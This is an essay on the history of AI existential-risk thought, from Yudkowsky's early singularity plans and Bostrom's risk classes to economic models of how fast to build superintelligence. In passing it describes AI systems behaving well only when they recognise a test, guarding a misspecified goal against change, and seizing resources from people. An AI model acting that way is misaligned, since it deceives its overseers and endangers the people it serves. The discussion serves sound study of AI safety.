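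In the essay's best-known passage, Yudkowsky writes that he has had enough of torture chambers, disease, old age and 150,000 deaths a day, and that people can end all of it. If he was right, each day of delay would mean another 150,000 deaths. The passage may be newer than the essay, however. A reader commenting on *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* could find no version earlier than one updated in 2000, and the 1996 announcement does not mention suffering. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a copy in which Yudkowsky projects from trends in computing that the singularity will come in 2021 and adds that he would like to bring it about sooner.

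### The premise that intelligence brings good values

Speed seemed safe to Yudkowsky because he believed a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. In December 1996 another member of the list questioned his certainty, and Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied with roughly this argument:

1. Minds pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. A person crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
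2. In humans these chains end in wishes that come from evolution or upbringing and have no further justification.
3. A superhuman mind would question every goal automatically, so it would look for one that justifies itself.
4. Such a goal would hold for all minds, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would.
5. The machine would therefore be ethical.

He admitted that the last step depended on whether this goal could override the ones the builders had put in. That made him wary of built-in rules such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which he thought could backfire badly. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he had no ethical objection to machines grinding people up for spare atoms.

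By 1997 he had a more formal version, which he reconstructed years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others. If none are, every outcome has a value of zero. The expected advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is then

p × (value if built − value if not built) + (1 − p) × (0 − 0)

The second part is always zero, so Yudkowsky concluded that people can decide as if life has a meaning. Since philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, he argued, people should build something intelligent enough to find it. He answered the fear that the machine would wipe out humanity by arguing that either this would be right, or nothing is right or wrong and the objection has no force.

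The arithmetic is correct, but the argument leaves out the danger that a machine could fully understand that human lives matter and still have no motive to protect them. Yudkowsky later realized he had assumed that any mind would have to act on what humans mean by "right". He warned that his memory of the old argument might be unreliable, but the 1996 email confirms that he assumed this at the time.

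The third step of the 1996 argument fails for a related reason. A mind needs some standard to question a goal, and its standards come from what it already values. A machine built to make paper clips can judge whether a new factory would help, but it can judge whether paper clips are worth making only by how many paper clips each answer would produce.

Researchers at OpenAI found a small example by accident in 2019. While they were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model kept writing fluent English but learned to make it sexually explicit, which the raters had marked very low. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. One weak model can't show what a superintelligence would do, but this model's skill at writing clearly did not depend on having the aim its makers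 intended.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's premise is more plausible. Nobody can write out human values in full, so a machine has to learn them, and learning what to value may involve some moral reasoning. Modern language models discuss ethics quite sensibly. But a machine that had learned human values would still need a reason to act on them.

### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had grown up distrusting calls for caution. In *Raised in Technophilia* he remembered seeing history as a struggle between engineers, who had raised living standards, and people who had opposed vaccination and anaesthetics. He still thought this view was partly right, and cited an estimate that drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good drugs.

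Yudkowsky's first doubts came from a debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts claimed that defending against molecular weapons would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb, and realised during the argument that humanity could die out. He decided that people had to develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already planned to do this, and he later thought it a bad sign that such a large discovery had changed only his reasons for the plan.

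In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a deadline of 2010 for AI that could improve itself, though he preferred 2005. Volunteers would write the core software openly, as others had done with Linux. Companies would then build an industry on it, because AI would make programming cheaper and more reliable. A non-profit institute would raise money, mainly from rich people in Silicon Valley. If American laws got in the way, the project might move to Australia or even China.

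That institute opened in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Yudkowsky soon came to think a small private team could do the work, so he dropped most of the plan for an industry. His deadline was much too early, but he was right that programming would suit AI especially well and that cheaper software would help pay for an AI industry.

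### Friendly AI and the decision to stop

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer counted on a machine becoming good by itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and described how engineers might design a benevolent mind. One of his main ideas was that the machine should treat its stated goals as a guess about what its programmers had meant, so that it would take their corrections as useful evidence rather than interference.

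Suppose the machine is 90 per cent sure it has understood its goal, and a plan will produce a benefit of 10 if it is right and a loss of 200 if it is wrong. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the machine should ask before acting. At 99 per cent certainty the expected value is +7.9, and it should go ahead. The design is sensible, but it protects people only while the machine has enough doubt, because a machine that is confident and wrong will act without consulting them.

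More computing power could also make the problem worse. According to Alex_Altair's wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, powerful computers let programmers with less understanding build AI by brute force, whereas Friendliness takes understanding. Faster chips therefore help people build AI in general more than they help them build Friendly AI. Neural networks fit this argument well, since developers made them far more capable without learning in much detail how they work.

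The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought the Institute had neglected politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quoted Yudkowsky's expectation that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and called this approach a fundamental error. Hibbard's argument was stronger, because even a perfect design protects nobody if a competitor ignores it, and persuading every competitor to be careful is a political task.

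Yudkowsky kept hoping to start programming until late 2002. Then he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." He had always found good reasons to accept the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but a fatal mistake is no less fatal because someone had good reasons for it or because every rival would have done worse.

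He found it hard to stop partly because other AI researchers respected people who wrote code or had raised money to do so. They had little respect for people who said they wanted to build a general AI but didn't yet know how. He also thought his colleagues could easily imagine a rival beating them, but that their own project killing six billion people never seemed quite real to them.

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that Yudkowsky would lose the race, because making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. He added that someone who worked on safety without a definite design would miss important things. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in reaching powerful AI faster with a plan that led to a bad outcome.

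Both had a point. Suppose a careful team has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first and a 90 per cent chance of success if it does, while a hasty team has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and a 5 per cent chance of success if it does. The careful team then has a 9 per cent chance of both finishing first and succeeding, compared with 2.5 per cent for the hasty team. Care is the better choice, but on these figures another team will probably finish before the careful one. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, which became one of the leading AI companies.

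The Institute also changed direction. It had set out to start an intelligence explosion, but ten years later *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave these fears a general name. He classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A person can recover from a car theft, a country from a recession, and humanity from thinning of the ozone layer. A fatal car crash is final on a personal scale, and a genocide is final on a national one. An existential risk is both worldwide and final, because the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

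By this definition, a world war that kills hundreds of millions of people might not be an existential disaster, since the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom stressed that such a war would still be horrible. He separated the two because humanity would have no chance to learn from an existential disaster.

Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. The other three depend on his idea of a posthuman civilisation, whose members have abilities far beyond those of present humans.

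| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | An attacker releases self-copying machines |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | A world government stops progress permanently |
| Shriek | A posthuman world achieves only a narrow part of what is desirable | One mind, copied into a computer, improves itself and takes over |
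| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends time on unproductive activities |

Among the bangs, Bostrom tentatively ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable, followed by nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he called this a subjective opinion. The ranking reflects what seemed close in 2001. Nanotechnology has since progressed slowly, which makes it hard to defend putting its misuse first.

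Bostrom also counted a permanent failure to advance as an existential disaster, which he called a "crunch". He argued that humanity would have no chance of reaching its potential without technology, although technology now created the greatest dangers. Joy's relinquishment could therefore be a crunch if it covered whole fields and lasted forever.

This part of the definition assumes that humanity should become posthuman. If ten billion people lived long, happy lives on Earth for a million years without becoming posthuman, Bostrom's definition would make that a catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. Those people can still accept everything he wrote about bangs, because extinction is terrible whether or not the assumption is right.

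### Choosing which technology comes first

Like von Neumann and Vinge, Bostrom doubted that a ban on a profitable technology would hold, but he thought people might have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines and virus detectors should come before engineered diseases.

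His most important example was superintelligence and nanotechnology. He thought destructive nanobots would be easier to build than a defence against them, so there would be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. A superintelligence could shorten that period by designing the defence quickly. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless people wanted to reach it by copying human brains into computers.

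Some invented figures illustrate the choice. Suppose a carefully built superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Once nanobots are possible, they have a 2 per cent chance of doing so each year until a defence exists. People working alone need ten years to build the defence, but with a superintelligence's help they need only one. The chance of surviving ten years without a defence is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent.

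| Order | Survive superintelligence | Survive nanobots | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Superintelligence first, with care | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Superintelligence first, in a hurry | 70% | 98% | 69% |

Developing superintelligence before nanotechnology raises the chance of survival by about 14 percentage points if the builders are as careful as they would otherwise have been. If hurrying to get there first raises the risk from superintelligence above about 25 per cent, the advantage disappears. The argument also requires nanotechnology to be close. If nanobots are fifty years away, hurrying replaces a 10 per cent risk with a 30 per cent one. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan also depended on superintelligence arriving before nanotechnology, but so far only AI has advanced much.

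Bostrom also thought that if a government insisted on developing assemblers without adequate controls, other countries should try persuasion first and be ready to attack as a last resort. His conclusion follows from his premises if the danger is near and certain, but governments rarely have such good information. An attack can also damage the cooperation that a worldwide agreement needs, as the dispute over Iran's nuclear sites did in 2026.

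### Why they still wanted superintelligence

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2003, attributes both the promise and the danger of superintelligence to its capability. A superintelligence would make almost any problem easier to solve, so it might cure diseases, end poverty and prevent a great deal of suffering. It might also become too powerful for anyone to stop. The outcome would depend mainly on its initial goals.

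He expected a friendly machine to stay friendly, because it would judge any change to itself by its existing goals. Someone who cares about a friend doesn't choose to become a person who wants to hurt that friend. By the same reasoning, if the builders mistakenly made a machine whose highest goal was to make paper clips, which here replace the park benches of 1998, it would protect that goal just as carefully. If people didn't get the goals right before the machine was powerful, they might never do so.

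Bostrom still concluded that the world should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, provided it did so with great care. He thought someone would eventually build it if it was possible, and that a successful machine would reduce the other dangers. But haste and care may conflict, as they did in Good's 1965 paper, and Bostrom gives no way to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

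Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in 2008 in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would decide too early that they understood it. One common mistake was to assume that a superintelligence would do something because it could. It could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, he wrote, but it would need a reason to want them, just as it would need a reason to cure cancer.

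Yudkowsky distinguished technical failures, in which a machine doesn't do what its designers intended, from philosophical ones, in which they intended the wrong thing. His technical example was a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise clouds. The story is probably a legend, but researchers have since documented many similar errors. Hibbard had suggested teaching machines to value human happiness by using expressions such as smiles. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard thought a superintelligence could easily tell these from happy people, but that ability alone would not make it care about the difference.

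Yudkowsky also sorted safety plans by how many people must cooperate. A small group can speed up a helpful technology, but slowing a harmful one takes most of the world, and stopping it takes everyone. In 2008 he therefore preferred to work on Friendly AI. He was cautious about how and when to build a technology he still hoped would end disease and death.

### Can anyone choose the order?

The most obvious objection to differential development is that nobody is in charge of it. Bostrom admitted that how much control "we" have depends on who "we" are. A charity can fund a few laboratories, but companies and armies also fund the technologies they want.

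Research also produces unintended results. Bostrom described Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work. Anyone sorting research into safe and dangerous projects would probably have classed this pest-control project as safe.

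Similarly, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems using people's judgments of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer. The method later turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions, and it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

Bostrom's own list also contains a conflict. He recommended surveillance because it would help governments enforce rules on dangerous technology, but he also feared that a world government might use advanced surveillance to stop progress permanently.

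These examples count against detailed plans for choosing the order in which technologies are developed more than against the idea itself. Scientists did agree to hold back from making mirror life, and more money for vaccines clearly helps defenders more than attackers. Choosing the order works best when the dangerous step is narrow and still far from any product. It is much harder when the protective technology is a version of the dangerous one, as Friendly AI is.

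In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that "tool" AI might be an easier path to safety and criticised the Institute for paying it too little attention. A tool AI would work out an answer and show it to people instead of acting on it. But companies have since built AI agents because customers want the work done, so people will not necessarily buy a safer kind of AI just because it exists. Karnofsky also complained about the Institute's past competence, and its director broadly accepted those complaints.

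### Did the warnings speed up AI?

People who explain that a technology could take over the world also tell ambitious listeners how valuable it would be. Researchers, enthusiasts and investors met at the Singularity Institute's conferences. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder, Demis Hassabis, approached the investor Peter Thiel, a major donor to the Institute, around its 2010 conference, and Thiel became an early backer of their company. Fear of what Google might do with DeepMind helped persuade Elon Musk and Sam Altman to start OpenAI in 2015. Some of OpenAI's staff later left, partly over safety concerns, and founded Anthropic.

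In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate general AI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and he had an interest in making his company's work look like the natural result of its critics' ideas. The deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 came from a university group in Toronto that the Institute had not influenced, and cheaper chips would have attracted investors sooner or later. The warnings probably led to particular companies being founded some years earlier, but it is much less clear that they brought powerful AI forward by as much.

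Even a few years matter if safety research needs them. A defender of the warnings can reply that they also led these companies to hire safety researchers, which might otherwise have happened much later. That is a real benefit, but Yudkowsky does not seem to think it outweighed the harm.

### Yudkowsky's second reversal

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read the AI's resulting goals from those numbers. Those goals may only loosely match what the training rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy.

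Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with slightly odd goals would still want energy and materials, and would be able to take them from people. They add that safety methods tested on weaker machines would have to work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. They therefore want governments to stop the race by treaty, monitor large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, destroy data centres that break the rules. In 1999, by contrast, Yudkowsky planned to evade restrictions on AI. He still favours raising human intelligence, so that more capable people might one day solve the problem.

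The philosopher William MacAskill answered that evolution is a poor model for AI training, because developers can, though imperfectly, test an AI in situations it has not yet met, look inside it and start again, none of which was possible in evolution. MacAskill also objected that a machine with somewhat wrong values need not want to kill everyone. It might prefer a safe and modest bargain to a risky attempt to seize power. And if abilities rise gradually, people can practise on a machine almost as strong as the next one, so the first critical test need not come as a complete surprise.

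This is a good reply to the certainty in the book's title. It is less reassuring about how companies behave, because practice on each machine helps only if they take the time to learn from it. In 2026, AI was already shortening the time between models. A machine may also behave well in tests because it recognises them.

Yudkowsky's record is another reason to doubt his confidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which predates the book, argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. In 1996 he was very sure that superintelligence would be good, and by 2025 he was nearly as sure that building it with current methods would be fatal. His later view rests on much better arguments, but a treaty can be worthwhile without his level of certainty. If a government put the risk at one in ten, the expected loss would still be over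 800 million lives.

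## Whether faster progress adds to the total danger: models from 2003 to 2026

A treaty of the kind Yudkowsky wants would delay the benefits of superintelligence along with the danger. The case for delay depends partly on whether slower progress lowers the total chance of catastrophe or only postpones it. The early writers mostly relied on intuition, but from 2003 onwards philosophers and economists tried to calculate the answer.

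### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with a case for haste. Starlight that could support happy lives is going to waste, and it will do so until people settle space. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Advanced computers could perform about 10⁴² operations a second with the resources of each star.
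3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.
4. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time.
5. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, and got over 10¹³ lives a second.

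Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though on these figures settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. A delay would lose only the beginning of a future that extinction would eliminate. If the stars can support life for a billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years, or one per cent of that time. The number of lives doesn't affect this result, since it appears on both sides of the comparison.

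The argument depends on strong ethical assumptions. It must count as a loss if future people never exist, the value of their lives must add up without limit, and a life in the distant future must matter about as much as one today. Bostrom thought the conclusion could hold with some discounting of the future, but it holds only if the discount is small. If people value each year 1 per cent less than the year before, and the number of lives stays level, the same one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of only about one year.

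Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, matter. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That loss would be terrible, but roughly comparable to the harm from world poverty or disease. If technology might let some of those people live extremely long lives, the speed of progress also matters, because they could die of old age before the technology arrives.

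He worked this out in much more detail 23 years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the machine kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

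(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable. If the machine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure applies only to a choice between building the machine now and never building it. When waiting makes the machine safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the danger is very high and safety work is slow. The best delay is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate pace, because very fast work makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow work makes it nearly useless.

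Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 more years on average, which works out to 2.5 per cent a year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. He also says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he will not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, but they show how much the case for moving quickly depends on whose lives count.

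### Danger per year and danger per step

Neither calculation shows how much danger a delay removes, which depends on the kind of danger. State risk, such as the risk from asteroids or nuclear war, builds up as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom, who called transition risk "step risk", and the newer term to the philosopher Toby Ord.

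Delaying superintelligence can increase one risk while reducing another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying itself each year until it has a safe superintelligence, which ends that danger. Building a superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of destroying the world, and each year of preparation lowers that risk by one percentage point. Waiting ten years adds a total of about 2 points of risk from other causes but cuts the risk from building it by 10 points, so the chance of survival rises from 80 to about 88 per cent.

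| Yearly risk | Yearly fall in transition risk | Survival if built now | Survival after ten years' wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 point | 80% | 88% |
| 0.2% | 0.1 point | 80% | 79% |
| 2% | 1 point | 80% | 74% |

Haste wins in the second case because preparation achieves little, and in the third because the world is too dangerous to wait in.

The best time to begin the transition is when another year of preparation would raise the chance of surviving it by the same proportion as another year of ordinary danger would lower the chance of reaching it. If ordinary danger carries a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, and the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every ten years, the best time is after about 28 years.

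Nobody has measured either number. Researchers have estimated from the record of past natural disasters that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent would have to come from human inventions rather than Moravec's asteroids. Estimates of the risk from inventions are mostly judgments. The speed of preparation is at least as uncertain, and a delay may remove no danger if nobody does any safety work during it.

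*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also suggests that better safety techniques may not always help when a company cares mainly about its own survival and gains, because such a company will accept more risk than is good for humanity. For example, a company willing to launch at a 10 per cent risk would wait if the danger were 20 per cent. A technique that lowers the danger to 10 per cent leads it to launch at once, which raises the risk this year even though the machine is safer.

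### Growth that buys safety

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually welcome faster growth. Aschenbrenner was circulating a draft of the idea by 2019 and published a working paper on it in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with pure state risk. Let A be the level of technology and h(A) the hazard rate at that level. The total hazard over all time is

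X = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the chance of surviving is e⁻ˣ. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the time the world spends at each level and halves the total hazard. If a dangerous stretch of technology carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year and takes a century to cross, the chance of getting through is 61 per cent. If the crossing takes 50 years, the chance is 78 per cent.

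Stopping technological progress permanently is the worst choice in this model, because a hazard that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain, as in Moravec's case for growth. This is a good argument against permanent relinquishment in a world that is already dangerous. It is much weaker against a pause, because ten years at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year add only about one percentage point to the total risk.

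Survival also requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might. Let A now stand for the most that society could consume, and x for the share it does consume, while it gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

h = kAᵃxᵇ

where k is a constant and b is larger than a. In their main example a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the hazard doubles. If they consume the same *amount* as before and spend all the new wealth on safety, x halves, so the hazard is 2 × ¼, or half what it was.

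Whether people will spend enough on safety depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and if γ is 2, each is worth half as much as the last. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which many economic studies suggest it is. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they need the income. As they grow richer, they have less use for more income and more to lose, so they buy safety faster than technology creates danger. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

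Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance, as they claim, but only by about 0.7 percentage points. On the same figures, cutting the hazard in every future year by 10 per cent would add about three points.

The result fails under several conditions, most of which the paper acknowledges. One is that protection improves with time but not with technology, as may be true of laws and treaties. Suppose the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because protection does not speed up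 with technology. The argument also covers only an equal acceleration of every technology, so it doesn't count against slowing dangerous inventions while speeding up protective ones, as Bostrom had proposed.

The answer is different again for transition risk, where the hazard depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the hazard at any moment is proportional to speed raised to some power z. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total hazard by 2^(z − 1). If z is 1, the total stays the same, because the world takes the same risky steps sooner. If z is 1.5, the total rises by 41 per cent. z might be this high if accidents are worse when several happen together. If z is 0.5, the total falls by 29 per cent. Nobody knows z for any important technology. Wealth may still make people more careful.

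Governments may also fail to buy the right amount of safety. In a discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich countries become. This is a serious objection, because the model has a single planner and no rivals. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version treats consumption as the cause of the danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. The newer model makes technology the cause, which largely meets his objection, but it still assumes that money can buy enough safety.

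Trammell and Aschenbrenner put their conclusion more carefully in a December 2025 version, writing that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Growth could still be too fast, and AI is the technology most likely to push it past that rate.

### The price of growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. People should keep using it until

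value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is 10. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and eventually the two sides become equal.

If γ is 1, the left side rises only with the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 per cent. People should then use the AI for four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side starts at 5, and they should never switch the AI on for either value of γ.

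In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for different benefits, including a literal singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

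When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth, because the good that consumption can do a person is limited. The benefit of a longer life has no such limit. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people may reasonably accept a considerable risk of early death in exchange. Kurzweil's promise of long life is therefore a much better argument for taking risks than his promise of abundance.

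Caring more about the distant future does not always make Jones's planner more cautious. With very little discounting, a singularity that also halves the death rate justifies a risk of over 90 per cent, since all later generations live longer too. This is partly because the birth rate stays fixed, so the lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a steady population, the limit is 50 per cent. But a planner who cares that much about later generations would lose little by waiting ten years for the lower death rate. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by even one percentage point, as Bostrom had argued in 2003.

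Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". He leaves out safety research, so AI never becomes less dangerous in his model. He also treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, because the risk to each individual is the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than his table suggests. The model is still useful for showing which disagreements matter. For example, two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about using it because one has a much stronger desire for wealth.

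### An urn with a black ball

In these models, danger is a smooth quantity that policy can raise or lower. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom instead compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

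Bostrom's main example is a history in which sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass is enough to make a nuclear weapon. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In the imagined history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to warn his colleagues without telling them why. Even if governments had closed every physics department, someone would have worked out the secret. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries after a few cities were destroyed.

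Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Most such disasters would not be existential.

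Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck. This is partly fair, since only survivors can look back on a safe record. But thousands of draws without a black ball are some evidence that black balls are rare.

Slower progress lowers the risk of drawing a black ball only if people use the time to build protection or learn to recognise a dangerous ball before they draw it. If each major invention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, 500 inventions carry a 39 per cent risk of at least one, whether they take a century or a decade. The urn is misleading in one respect, because an invention's colour can depend on what people have already invented. An engineered virus, for example, is less dangerous in a world that can make a vaccine in a week. Bostrom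 partly allows for this by saying that a vulnerability can close when a defence arrives.

Critics have objected more to Bostrom's remedy. A general defence would require constant surveillance of everyone and a much stronger world government, perhaps before the dangerous technology exists. Robin Hanson replied to an early version in 2018 that a world government could itself make a suicidal mistake, with no independent power left to resist it. Bostrom himself had listed a repressive world government among the existential risks in 2002. In the paper he says that firm policy conclusions would require further considerations. For engineered diseases he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of selling the machines to everyone. These seem a better place to start, since they are useful even if no technology would destroy civilisation by default.

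### A century of progress in a decade

Slower progress helps most in these models when people can use the extra time for laws, treaties and safety research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could remove most of that time. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, they expect perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. According to a summary of the paper, this could happen without software that improves itself, even if computing power stopped growing soon and algorithms improved more slowly.

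The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb. At ten times the speed, governments would have two and a half years to reach such a treaty, and they would face several comparable problems at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, a race for resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. They argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI, because some decisions will come early and be hard to reverse. Their forecast assumes that research will not have to wait long for experiments and factories, whereas Max More had objected to Vinge that it would. Such delays might give institutions some of the time they need.

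In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a government should control a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. People learn about the danger partly by using the technology more and partly as time passes. If a harmful side effect takes five years to appear, a technology that doubles in scale every year will be 32 times larger by then, while one that doubles every five years will be only twice as large.

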